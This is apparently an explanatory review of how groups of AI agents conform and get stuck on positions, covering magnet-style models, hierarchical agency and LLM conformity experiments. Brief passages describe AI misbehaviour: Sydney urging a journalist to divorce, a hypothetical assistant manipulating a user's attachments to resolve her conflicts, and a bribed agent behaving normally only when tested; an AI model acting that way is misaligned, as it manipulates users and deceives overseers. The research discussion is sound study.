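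They also place the players on a ring, so that each has only two neighbours. If neither option is better, the chance that everyone ends up on a given option is almost equal to its initial share. If one option is better, a fixed number of initial adopters makes its universal adoption nearly certain, however large the ring. With the same preference, a fully connected group can stay stuck for a very long time, while the better option spreads easily on the ring. All-A and all-B are Nash equilibria in both arrangements, so listing those two equilibria would not show this difference.

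### When the match with the magnet breaks down

A magnet's energy depends only on which way its spins point, and physicists can calculate its long-run behaviour from that energy. Blume and Durlauf show that some groups of agents have no equivalent quantity. Suppose three agents stand in a line and choose between A and B. Each wants to match the average of its neighbours and gets a bonus of 0.1 for choosing A. All three start on B. If an agent at the end switches to A first, it loses 0.9, and the middle agent then gains 0.1 by switching because its neighbours are split. The total change is -0.8. If the middle agent switches first, it loses 0.9 and the end agent then gains 1.1, for a total of +0.2. Both orders lead to the same state, so no quantity that depends only on the state can account for the agents' gains and losses.

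The mismatch arises because the middle agent divides its attention between two neighbours, while each end agent gives the middle one its full attention. The magnet's energy has an equivalent only if the agents in each pair influence each other equally strongly. Teams of AI agents will often violate this condition. For example, a coding agent may follow a planner's messages closely while the planner hardly reads what the coder writes.

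Researchers can follow the dynamics of such a group even without an energy. Blume and Durlauf analyse a population that mixes conformists, who want to match the average, with contrarians, who want to differ from it. Everyone also leans somewhat towards A. If choices are fairly sharp and the two kinds are equally numerous and equally strong-willed, the group has a single resting point, on the side of A. If contrarians are rare enough, two more resting points appear on the side of B. Only the lower of these two is stable, for the same reason as in the case of the three solutions above.

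### Payoffs and responses

The game-theoretic and complex-systems framings share much of their mathematics and differ mostly in what researchers take as given and what they ask. A game theorist usually starts with payoffs, works out how sensible players would respond to them, and looks for equilibria. A complex-systems researcher can start with measured responses, without knowing what produced them, and ask how the group's behavior will change over time. Barfuss and colleagues describe a similar split between economists, who mostly study whether learning converges to an equilibrium, and statistical physicists, who are interested in the cases where it doesn't.

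Starting from responses has an advantage with language models because often nobody knows what payoffs to assign them. In the *Conformity* experiments, agents saw the others' opinions and had to state their own. The prompt gave them no incentive to agree or disagree, so any payoff table would have been a guess.

The drawback is that different motives can produce the same curve. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive a more general version of the logit rule by assuming that a decision-maker starts from a habit and that moving away from it takes effort. The probability of each option is then its habitual probability multiplied by an exponential function of its payoff, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. With unlimited resources the decision-maker always picks the best option, and with none it follows its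 habit.

In the example with β = 2, an agent that gets no bonus for A but habitually chooses it 60 percent of the time has almost the same response curve as an agent with no such habit that earns the bonus of 0.1. A researcher who fitted h to either curve would get about 0.1. Doubling all the payoffs would distinguish the two agents, because it would halve the habit's effect on h but not the bonus's. But a researcher can't do this if the payoffs were never specified. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, distinguish "as if" models, which only describe an agent's behaviour, from models of the agent's actual reasoning process. A fitted response curve is an as-if model, and may describe the agents accurately without explaining why they conform.

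Agents' reasons for their choices matter when someone wants to change the incentives. In the game-theoretic analysis, all-B remains a Nash equilibrium until the bonus for A exceeds 1. For noisy agents with β = 2, the resting point near all-B disappears at a bonus of about 0.27, so anyone who relied on the Nash calculation would pay almost four times as much as necessary. But the lower figure depends on agents responding to a large bonus as they did to a small one. If they leaned towards A out of habit, or if a bigger bonus made them think harder, the measured curve might no longer apply.

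Game theory is also much better suited to analyzing strategy and deception. Suppose somebody secretly pays one of the 50 agents to steer the group to B. A game theorist can add the payment to that agent's payoffs and work out when the agent would benefit from lying, whether a threat would be believable, and which penalty would remove the temptation. These questions can't be answered from a fitted response curve. If the agent expected a test, it would answer like the others, and its curve would look normal. Even an honest agent might look ahead and, when the group is just short of the dividing line, choose A at a small immediate loss to tip everyone into the better state. Blume and Durlauf's dynamics leave this out because their agents respond only to what the others are doing now.

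In *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group*, the Prague group credits game theory with letting people reason clearly about cooperation, defection and threats between agents at the same level. The group calls this "horizontal" game theory and wants a "vertical" counterpart for the relations between a composite agent and its parts.

The single-agent framing also remains useful. A tester has to examine an agent alone to find out what it would do without outside influence, and this may be most of what matters when one system acts by itself or is far stronger than everything around it. In the game, such a test shows the preference for A but not β. It may not even give the right value of h, because h in the *Conformity* study describes how agents lean when they can see other agents' opinions, and they could lean differently in isolation.

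### Work that joins the framings

Evolutionary game theory combines payoffs with trajectories. Biologists developed it for populations in which nobody reasons about strategy and successful types become more common. In its best-known equation, the replicator equation, a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average. If x is the share of agents on A in the example, x changes at a rate of x(1 - x)(2x - 0.9). This rate is zero at 0, 0.45 and 1, the same three equilibria that the game theorist found, but the equation also gives the direction of movement between them. A population that starts with less than 45 percent of its agents on A moves toward all-B, and one that starts with more moves toward all-A. The set of starting points that lead to a given state is its basin of attraction. The replicator equation can also describe learning if the population shares are treated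 as the probabilities with which one agent picks each action.

Barfuss and colleagues build on this connection to join complex-systems science with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI agents learn by trial and error from rewards. They argue that the two fields have complementary weaknesses. Complex-systems models of cooperation are simple enough to analyse but usually treat individuals as crude imitators. Learning simulations allow much more sophisticated agents but take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret. They propose replacing the noisy learning algorithm with equations for its average behaviour and studying those equations with the tools of complex-systems science.

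One example is a game between two agents who share an environment. Both do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect and exploit the other. Each agent that defects adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the environment collapses. After a collapse, both agents suffer a heavy loss at every step, and the chance of recovery is only 1 percent per step. The agents know none of this in advance and have to learn it from their rewards.

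What they learn depends on how much they care about future rewards. Economists express this with a discount factor, which is 0 for an agent that cares only about the present and close to 1 for a very patient one. Below about 0.7 the agents always end up defecting, and above about 0.85 they always end up cooperating. In between, both outcomes are stable, and which one the agents reach depends on their starting strategies. When Barfuss and colleagues slowly raised the discount factor while the agents kept learning, the pair tipped into cooperation at about 0.83. When they lowered it again, cooperation survived down to 0.7, so a game with explicit payoffs can show the same hysteresis as the magnet.

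Barfuss and colleagues also followed two runs that started almost exactly on the boundary between the basins. Both seemed to settle after about 180 steps and hardly moved for more than 200 steps. Then one went to cooperation and the other to defection. A tester who stopped at step 300 would have wrongly concluded that both runs had reached the same stable result. Learning generally slows down near such a boundary, so the researchers suggest that developers could use the slowdown as an early warning that a group is close to tipping.

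These results come from equations that model two agents and average out chance. Chance can matter a good deal, since comparisons with full simulations have shown that randomness in learning makes cooperation more likely. Barfuss and colleagues think it highly likely that the same phenomena occur in large learning systems, but they list the conditions for them as an open question. Applying the method to language-model agents would take a further step, because the equations need a reward for every outcome and many groups of these agents receive no rewards while they interact.

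## Can there be a theory of agents made of other agents?

Game theory describes well how a company deals with rivals, customers and suppliers. The company also deals with its own employees, who make up the company and decide what it does. This is an example of hierarchical agency, in which agents consist of other agents. The larger agent is called the superagent, and its members are called subagents. A department is both, since it belongs to a company and consists of people.

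The Prague group wants a "vertical" game theory that would describe these relations between levels. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* gives the example of a team at odds with its company. Both are superagents made of people, and they compete for the loyalty of the same people.

A cult is harder to describe because its members approve of what they are doing and want what the cult wants. Under a theory based only on whether people get what they want, nothing is wrong. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit said that members lose some of their agency to the cult, until an observer can sensibly think of them as slightly robotic people who carry out its strategy. In a family that works well, by contrast, belonging makes the members more capable. A superagent can also lose agency to its members, and weaken or fall apart. Kulveit agreed with Filan that cancer is a failure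 of this sort, in which one part of the body stops cooperating with the rest.

### When is a group an agent?

Kulveit borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, people use the laws of physics. In the design stance, they consider what the thing was built to do, and in the intentional stance, they treat it as having beliefs and desires. "The cat is chasing the mouse" is a very short intentional description that predicts a lot, while a physical description of the cat would be enormously long. Kulveit calls something an agent if the intentional description is short and efficient.

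*Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an essay written as a conversation between Kulveit and the AI model Claude, applies the test to groups. A crowd in a shopping mall fails because its movements are easier to predict from what each person wants and the physics of crowds than from any aim of the crowd. An ant colony probably passes, because "it wants to grow and protect its queen" may predict more than a list of every encounter between ants. A company passes easily, since journalists and competitors constantly explain companies by the companies' strategies and beliefs about the market, and these explanations often work.

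The result of the test depends on the question. A rival trying to guess whether a company will cut its prices does well to treat it as one agent, but someone trying to guess next year's budget may do better to treat it as five competing departments. This fits Kulveit's interest in systems where the intentional stance is useful for at least two levels. He admits he has no satisfactory account of what separates a real superagent from a set of agents that happen to be together.

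The test is also lenient about what counts as a part. A commenter under the founding post described a neural network with three layers. An observer can call it one agent or three agents passing messages to each other, and the training process is identical either way. Being able to describe a system as several agents is therefore weak evidence that the division matters. To show that it matters, the description has to predict something that the simpler one misses.

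### Three requirements

Kulveit wants three things from a mathematical theory of such systems. The first is that objects at every level be of the same type. If workers are agents but their votes add up to a contract, the theory can't be applied at the next level, because a contract can't join a larger group and vote. A theory that meets this requirement is called scale-free, since the same mathematics applies to the employee, the department and the company.

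The theory must also be able to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where a superagent gains agency at its members' expense. Finally, it must represent intentions. A company can have beliefs that its employees don't share, and it can have goals about those employees, such as making them more loyal.

Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and combining preferences, has trouble with the first requirement. Some of its rules turn individual rankings into a group ranking, which looks like the same type of object but may not be coherent. Suppose three flatmates rank three flats as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the household has no favourite. Kulveit's main complaint is that influence runs only upwards. Individuals produce a collective decision, but the theory cannot easily express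 what the collective wants from them.

In a market, traders set the prices, and the prices in turn enrich some traders and ruin others. Researchers have used this structure to model a single mind. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that estimates whether mathematical statements are true by running an internal market in which simple traders bet against each other. In a related model by Caspar Oesterheld and others, tiny agents bid to control the next action, and the winner receives whatever reward it brings. Every agent also gets an allowance, so a good one that has had a long run of bad luck can eventually bid again.

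Kulveit thinks markets are a very good topic to study, but that bids and prices are too limited a way for agents to interact. People in a company also advise one another and make side deals, and even a few deals outside the market can change how the market behaves. A pure market also tends to squeeze out participants with less computing power, so it is a poor model for a person who hopes to treat all of his desires decently.

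Scott Garrabrant developed Cartesian frames, a way to divide the world into an agent and its environment and to regroup the pieces flexibly. The frames represent what an agent could do, but not its goals. Kulveit notes that nobody can write "the cult wants its members to be more cultish" in this language. He prefers Garrabrant's newer work on factored sets, but doesn't consider it sufficient either.

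### Active inference

Kulveit finds active inference, a neuroscience theory developed by Karl Friston and others, the most promising candidate. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can correct its model of the world or move the body to make the prediction come true. For example, someone who predicts holding a cup of tea, but isn't holding one, can reduce the error by picking up the cup. Both responses reduce free energy, which is roughly a measure of how badly the agent's model fits what it senses.

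This lets the theory describe perception and action in the same terms. Beliefs and goals are both predictions, and predictions can pass up and down between levels, so the theory might suit superagents. For example, a company's wish for loyal employees would be a prediction that they will be loyal, which the company acts to fulfil.

Filan objected that if the aim is only to make the prediction of a cup come true, looking at a photograph of a cup should be enough. People ordinarily revise a belief that doesn't match the world, but try to change the world when it doesn't match a desire. Active inference restores some of this difference with "fixed priors", which are predictions that don't update. A cold animal can't just learn to expect a low body temperature, so it has to warm itself. Kulveit suggests that evolution fixed a few such predictions and that people learn the rest, such as expecting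 to wear a sweater outdoors in cold weather.

It isn't clear what would play this part in a company. A rule against insolvency might, but directors can change most of what a company aims at, and no one has shown which of a company's predictions are fixed. A group of free-energy minimisers also doesn't automatically minimise its collective free energy, and simulations of two- and three-player games have produced cases where it doesn't. Kulveit himself compares the mathematics of active inference to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists still disagreed about which formulations were equivalent, and he suspects that attempts to explain everything with free energy go too far.

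### Which part of a person should an AI obey?

Hierarchical agency matters even for one person with one AI, if the person has conflicting desires. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* uses "principal" to mean whoever an AI should be aligned with, and calls a principal with conflicting desires "self-unaligned". Its toy model is a system H whose parts share one model of the world, so they agree about what each choice would lead to, but want different things. An aggregation rule, such as voting, turns their desires into a decision. An alignment procedure takes H as input and is supposed to produce an aligned AI.

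Suppose a woman has a job offer abroad and lets an AI assistant answer it for her. Three parts of her care about the answer, and each rates accepting and declining from 0 to 10.

| Part | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 6 | 4 |
| Curiosity | 6 | 5 |
| Attachment to family | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 12 | 18 |

She accepts the job by two to one if the parts vote, but declines it by 18 to 12 if the assistant adds up their ratings. Both rules are defensible, though voting ignores how much each part cares, and adding assumes that a 6 from ambition means the same as a 6 from curiosity. Learning more about the job won't settle the matter, because the parts already agree on the facts. A developer who builds an assistant to "do what the user wants" has chosen one of these rules, perhaps without noticing.

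The founding post also warns that under some definitions of alignment, an AI that counts as aligned would have a reason to make its principal less conflicted. An assistant that tries to please every part of the woman can't succeed now, but it could if it gradually loosened her attachment to her family. Both rules would then yield "accept", and by those definitions the assistant would have done its job perfectly.

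Kulveit gave Filan the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, which told a New York Times journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should get divorced. Most people took this as blatant misalignment, and Kulveit doesn't dispute that. But the journalist presumably wanted a juicy interview, and he got a famous article out of it. Microsoft, meanwhile, had told the model to be engaging. When instructions conflict and nobody has said how to resolve the conflict, almost any behaviour is aligned with something.

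Yudkowsky long ago proposed an answer called coherent extrapolated volition. Very roughly, the AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Kulveit objects that the proposal has no equations, so it doesn't specify how a person's desires may change along the way. He would like a theory precise enough to define something like kindness, in the sense people mean when they tell a friend to be kind to himself. With such a theory, one could measure the difference between an "internal dictatorship", in which one desire suppresses the others, and a mind whose desires trust the whole.

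### Free-energy equilibria

The group's most developed mathematics so far concerns agents at the same level. *Free-Energy Equilibria* (Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper co-written by Kulveit, combines game theory with active inference. Hyland's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A Computational Perspective on Incentives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gives the definitions and proofs in full.

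Each agent in the model has a habitual way of acting, a utility for every possible course of events, and a number β that measures how strongly utility moves it away from habit. It chooses its policy, meaning its rule for acting on what it has observed, to make the following quantity as small as possible:

G = (distance from habit) − β × (expected utility)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares the future the agent expects under its new policy with the future it would expect if it followed its habits. A set of policies is a free-energy equilibrium if no agent can lower its own G by changing its policy while the others keep theirs. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium with G in place of utility.

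In a game where everyone moves once, every player follows Ortega and Braun's version of the logit rule, in which choices depend on both habit and payoff. Suppose an agent habitually chooses A 90 percent of the time, and B's payoff is now 1 higher than A's. The agent still chooses A about 77 percent of the time with β = 1, but only about 31 percent of the time with β = 3.

Hyland proves that as β grows without limit, these equilibria approach Nash equilibria. A matching result holds for agents who coordinate through a shared signal. A free-energy equilibrium always exists in one-move games, but it is not known whether one always exists when agents act repeatedly and see only part of what is going on. The proofs hold the agents' beliefs about the world fixed and assume that every agent knows the rules and the other agents' utilities and policies. That is a lot of knowledge for agents who are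 supposed to have limited powers of thought, though the framework itself allows for mistaken beliefs.

Measured against Kulveit's requirements, the model represents beliefs and goals well. An agent can even have preferences about what other agents see and do, so a player that stood for a company could want its employees to behave loyally. But the modeller would have to add the company as a separate player, because nothing in the definition makes it out of the employees. *Free-Energy Equilibria* takes a step towards composing agents by comparing the equilibria with what would happen if the agents minimised their free energy jointly. The comparison could show how much a group loses by not acting as a single agent, but not how it would come to act as one. Hyland's thesis describes that question as "largely unsolved".

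*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2026) models groups directly by assigning every possible coalition an energy based on synergy, the value its members create only together. If two agents are worth 1 each alone and 3 as a pair, their synergy is 1. For three agents, the calculation also subtracts the synergies of the pairs, which leaves only the value that requires all three. The free energy of the whole system is lowest when the probability of each coalition is proportional to e^(β × value). With β = 1, a coalition worth 3 is then about 2.7 times as likely as one worth 2. This may help predict which groups form. But a coalition here, which has a value and a probability, is still a different type of object from an agent, which has beliefs that it revises.

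### Agents as probability distributions

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) propose a model that does meet the first requirement. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, an agent favours the outcomes it considers likely. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probability for an outcome to a power that reflects the agent's weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products to add up to 1. The composite is also a probability distribution, so it can be part of a larger composite. The last step of a language model works much like this, because adding up scores for each possible next word amounts to multiplying probabilities.

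An agent's welfare is the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the outcomes that occur. It benefits from membership if this average is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own. Take two agents with equal weights who both strongly favour tea but differ about the alternatives:

| | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Welfare of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.36 |
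| Agent 2 alone | 90% | 1% | 9% | −0.36 |
| Simple average | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.45 |
| Multiplied and rescaled | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% | −0.32 |

Multiplying the two agents' probabilities makes both better off because it concentrates probability on what they agree about, while averaging makes both worse off. Lee and colleagues prove that averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. Averaging amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide for the group, and the others may dislike that member.

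Multiplying the agents' probabilities can benefit everyone only if there are at least three outcomes. With two, the composite's probability always lies between those of the two agents. If one is 60 percent sure of tea and the other 90 percent, the more confident agent loses. If they favour different drinks, both lose. Even with many outcomes, there are some sets of agents for which no choice of weights will benefit them all.

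An agent can benefit from joining a group even when its own parts do not, and this is the result that bears most directly on hierarchies. Suppose Agent 1 consists of two equal subagents. The first gives tea 98 percent and coffee and juice 1 percent each. The second gives tea about 50 percent, coffee 49 and juice less than 1. Multiplied together, they yield exactly Agent 1. When Agent 1 joins Agent 2, its own welfare rises, but the welfare of the first subagent falls from −0.11 to −0.31 and that of the second from −0.73 to −0.83. Similarly, a merger can be good for a company and bad for every department in it. Checking only whether the members of an alliance are content may therefore miss harm to their parts.

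Lee and colleagues also apply the model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a language model to be helpful makes a hostile persona easier to bring out. Developers often strengthen a friendly persona while keeping the language model's overall behaviour close to what it was. If the limit on overall change is tight enough, the friendly persona's gain has to be offset, either by other friendly components losing weight or by a hostile one gaining it. The theoretical model also implies that, for the same small overall change, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than strengthening the friendly persona alone.

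These are theorems about distributions, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that such personas exist as identifiable parts of any particular model. Their results show that any distribution can be split into any number of distinct subagents in many ways, so the theorems can't determine which split, if any, corresponds to something real in the network. The theory also covers only a single moment and treats the members as given, so it can't describe a composite that wants its members to change, such as a cult or a company that wants loyalty.

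Richard Ngo, one of the three authors, has a broader programme. Shallow Review lists his essay *Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency* beside Kulveit's among the outputs of this small field. One practical hope is that developers could find the subagents inside a network and watch their activity for signs of lying. This wouldn't be fully reliable, since harmless-looking subagents might combine to do something surprising. One theory may also not fit every scale, because how far ahead an agent plans may depend on how quickly competition can eliminate it. A company that no rival could bankrupt within ten years can make ten-year investments. A theory that leaves out such pressures will miss much of what distinguishes a company from a cell.

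### Does anyone need a single theory?

A commenter under *Hierarchical Agency* pointed out that economics, political science and psychology do without a theory of agents made of other agents. Researchers in those fields use mathematics for particular parts of a system and combine several tools to understand the whole. The commenter worried that, for cultural reasons, people in AI alignment favour formal theories too much. He also asked whether the real question is simply whether the agent at the top of the hierarchy is aligned.

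Kulveit answered the question about the top level by pointing out that a higher-level agent isn't necessarily more powerful. A university's Tea Appreciation Society is a superagent and its members are subagents, but the society is much less powerful than they are. Aligning the agent at the highest level may therefore achieve very little.

Kulveit replied that alignment differs from psychology in its need for mathematics, because people will have to specify how an AI's values may develop, and the specification has to hold up as the AI becomes more intelligent. For example, a trainer could tell a model in plain words to make what it reads "less surprising", or could give it an exact formula for the difference between two distributions. Heavy training may push what the model takes "surprising" to mean far from what the trainer meant, but the meaning of a formula doesn't drift in this way.

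This is a good argument for exact definitions in training, but not for a single theory of cells, minds and companies. A formula for kindness that worked only for an AI with conflicting instructions would meet the need Kulveit describes. An exact formula for the wrong thing would also be dangerous, since a capable AI would pursue it exactly.

The commenter also doubted that a human mind is usefully described as several agents, and thought this idea was more popular among computer scientists than neuroscientists. Filan wasn't sure he accepted the idea either. If their doubts are justified, the theory would lose some of its best-known examples, though companies and states would remain.

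Kulveit's comparison with game theory suggests that such a theory is still far off. Before John von Neumann and others created game theory, people had scattered ideas about conflict from war, gambling and board games, and few suspected that one piece of mathematics could cover them all. Finding it took some of the best mathematicians of the twentieth century. In 2024 Kulveit called the search for a vertical counterpart to game theory "a bit of a moonshot", and he did not claim that active inference already provided one. The Prague group splits its time between this search and more tractable work, such as experiments in which language models negotiate.

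No theory yet meets all three requirements. Two existing models, for example, can't express what goes wrong in the cult. In Lee and colleagues' model, a convert whose probabilities have come to match the cult's neither gains nor loses by belonging. In Hyland's, a convert whose habits already serve the cult, and who wants nothing else, has no reason to change. A better theory would have to compare converts with the people they were before, or measure their agency separately from their satisfaction. Kulveit considers how to measure agency an open question.

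## When does a group of AI agents settle on a position its members lean against?

The magnet model can predict what a group of AI agents will do only if researchers first measure how strongly the agents respond to one another. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, measured this for ten language models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. They started with a choice between meaningless options, so that no agent had a reason to prefer either one.

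### Agreement without a reason

The two options are letters, such as k and z. At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents with their current choices, and asks which option it supports. The agent doesn't see its own last choice, has no memory of earlier steps, and isn't told to agree with anyone. Language models often favor one label over another, especially "yes" over "no". This bias is weak with single letters, and the researchers cancelled the rest by swapping the letters at random between steps.

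Groups of 50 agents started evenly split and had ten rounds to agree. With Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, all 20 groups ended in complete agreement, while with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, none did. Llama 3 70B groups moved clearly towards agreement but did not reach it within the ten rounds. The researchers also ran a group of 150 Llama agents, separated the two camps after ten rounds, and let each camp continue on its own. The groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

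To find out why the models differed, the researchers measured how likely an agent is to choose an option at each level of support for it. Nine of the ten models followed the S-shaped curve of the logit rule, with h = 0 because neither option was better:

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the exception and sometimes went against small majorities. Near an even split, one more agent in a hundred supporting A raises the chance that the next agent chooses A by about β percentage points, where β is the majority force. Small majorities therefore fade when β is below 1 and grow when it is above 1.

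Complete agreement takes a stronger majority force than that. With β = 2, an agent in a group that has nearly agreed still picks the minority option about 2 percent of the time. A group of 50 then has about one dissenter at any moment and soon agrees completely, while a group of 1,000 has about 20 and almost never does. The expected number of dissenters among N agents is roughly N × e^(−2β), which equals one when β = ½ ln N. By this formula, complete agreement needs a majority force of about 1.7 in a group of 30, 2.2 in a group of 80 and 3.5 in a group of 1,000.

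For most models, β fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which its agents could no longer fully agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required level at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study, so its limit is unknown.

These limits apply to unanimity, so they can make large groups sound more divided than they are. By the same formula, a group of Llama agents at its limit of 30 would have about 96 percent of its members on one side, which most people would call agreement. In still larger groups, β can fall below 1, and then no majority lasts. The researchers found no major difference between models or list lengths in simple counting tasks, so trouble reading long lists may not explain the decline in β.

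Models that scored higher on a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning generally had higher limits. De Marzo and colleagues compared these limits with Dunbar's number, the roughly 200 personal relationships a person can maintain. The comparison is loose because these agents only read a list of choices, while human groups, as ScienceAlert points out, hold together through language, institutions and shared goals. De Marzo told Dolan that following the majority is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself" (*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, 2026).

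### Options that agents care about

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo and four colleagues replaced the letters with meaningful positions. They used nine newer models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as "globalism" and "nationalism", or "cats" and "dogs". The procedure was otherwise nearly the same, with 50 agents that had no memory and updated one at a time.

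In the study's main example, agents running Google's Gemma 3 27B choose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split consistently settled on gender self-identification. When 70 percent of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups settled on gender self-identification and others on biological sex classification. When 90 percent started on biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed there, which the study counts as collective misalignment.

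Gemma groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", however, settled on renewable energy from every starting point. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents also returned to their preferred side on the gender pair. Whether a group can get stuck therefore depends on both the model and the question.

When the researchers measured the response curve again, it was shifted sideways and matched the full logit rule, P = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)]. The bias h is the size of the opposing majority that would cancel an agent's lean. With h = 0.1, an agent is undecided when m = −0.1, meaning 55 percent of the others are on B.

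Each combination of model and opinion pair has its own β and h, so the raw curves differ in position and steepness. When the researchers plotted the agents' choices against β(m + h) instead of m, almost all of the curves overlapped. This is good evidence that the models share a type of response. It is weaker evidence for the exact formula, because fitting β and h already lines up the middles and slopes of the curves, so another S-shaped function might fit about as well. The main conclusions would still hold in that case, since any sufficiently steep S-shaped response can give a group two lasting states.

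### The boundary of the metastable region

The resting points of a large group are the solutions of m = tanh[β(m + h)], which on a graph are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. Suppose the agents lean towards A, so h is positive. If β is above 1 and h is small, the curve crosses the diagonal three times, and the lowest crossing is a lasting state on the side of B. As h increases, the curve shifts to the left and the two lower crossings move towards each other. They merge when the curve just touches the diagonal, and for any larger h the lasting state on the side of B no longer exists.

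Where the curve touches the diagonal, both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve at a resting point is β(1 − m²), so

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β).

Putting this value of m into the equation for resting points and solving for h gives the boundary:

h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group can get stuck on the side its members lean against if β is above 1 and h is smaller than h_c.

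With β = 2, the boundary is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The coordination game described earlier has h = 0.1, which is below this boundary. It has lasting states near m = 0.97 and m = −0.93, so a large group that starts with more than about 60 percent of its agents on B stays mostly on B. With h = 0.3, the group always returns to A. A large group that starts entirely on B still needs about 11 rounds to reach an even split, because it moves very slowly past the values of m where the lower lasting state existed at smaller h. A tester who stopped after five rounds would find more than 85 percent of the agents still on B and might wrongly conclude that the group was stuck.

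The boundary also shows how strong a lean the majority can override. The last column of this table gives the probability that an agent at the boundary chooses A when the others are evenly split.

| Majority force β | Boundary h_c | Chance of choosing A in an evenly split group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 99% |

At β = 2, a group can get stuck on the position its members lean against only if their preference is fairly mild. At β = 4, a group can stay on B even if its members would choose A almost every time in an evenly split group. This matters because larger models in the study tended to have a higher majority force than smaller models from the same family, although the difference was pronounced only for Qwen2.5. Their biases did not change consistently with size. They were slightly stronger in the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models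 and much weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 model.

Chance can carry a small group across the dividing point. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, roughly one in twelve evenly split groups of 50 would drift to B, and about one in six would do so if a coin toss decided each agent's starting choice. A group of 1,000 would practically never drift to B from an even start. But if it were already at B, it would practically never leave, while a smaller group would be more likely to.

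### How many groups could get stuck?

More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell inside the boundary for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. The study calls the latter two models Gemini and ChatGPT. Both are small, fast models from 2025, and the researchers ran them with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum.

A pair inside the boundary has a lasting state on the disfavoured side, but something still has to bring the group there, such as an initial majority, outside influence or bad luck. These percentages therefore don't mean that 60 percent of groups go wrong. Groups get stuck most easily on pairs where h is close to zero, so the agents hardly care which side wins. A group that settles on tea although its members very slightly prefer coffee counts the same as one that abandons a strong conviction.

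The researchers tested the boundary on 20 random pairs for each model, starting ten groups per pair with 95 percent of the agents on the disfavoured side. The boundary correctly separated the pairs whose groups stayed on that side from those whose groups returned to the favoured one. The test is useful because the researchers estimated β and h from individual answers, without fitting them to these outcomes. It is also fairly easy for the theory to pass, because agents without memory that see only a list of choices have little to respond to except the size of the majority. An accurate response curve therefore contains nearly everything needed to predict the group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about its own experiments, in which agents see how many of their contacts have shared a post. When agents have memory, their successive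 decisions depend on one another, and the group's behaviour no longer follows from the same curve.

The study's other checks mostly support the shape of the curve. For two models, it hardly changed when the researchers varied the temperature setting, which controls the randomness of a model's answers. For three models, it also held across five different openings to the prompt, including one that described a survey and one that described a group discussion. But the fitted values of β and h changed with the wording, enough to move some pairs across the boundary, so the share of pairs inside it depends partly on the prompt. All five versions also listed the opinions and asked for a bare answer, so they don't show what would happen if agents could explain themselves.

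Group size had a different effect here than in the letter experiments. For three models and three opinion pairs, β stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, while the bias tended to shrink, so larger groups would be at least as likely to get stuck as groups of 50. The two studies used different models as well as different kinds of options, so it's unclear which change was responsible.

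### How a group remembers what its members forget

A group that can settle on either position should show hysteresis, like a magnet that stays magnetised after the field is removed. To test this, the researchers added agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 ordinary Gemma agents. They started with 30 agents fixed on biological sex classification, gradually reduced them to zero, then added agents fixed on gender self-identification until there were 30. They then ran the whole sequence in reverse. At each stage, they gave the ordinary agents some time to settle and recorded their average opinion.

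The group's opinion under the same conditions differed depending on the direction from which it reached them. With no fixed agents present, it could hold either opinion, depending on which fixed agents had been there before. It switched opinions abruptly, and only after the opposing influence passed a tipping point. When the researchers repeated the experiment with other models and opinion pairs, the observed tipping points clustered around the values the theory predicted from β and h. By contrast, a group choosing between renewable and non-renewable energy returned to its original opinion once the fixed agents left.

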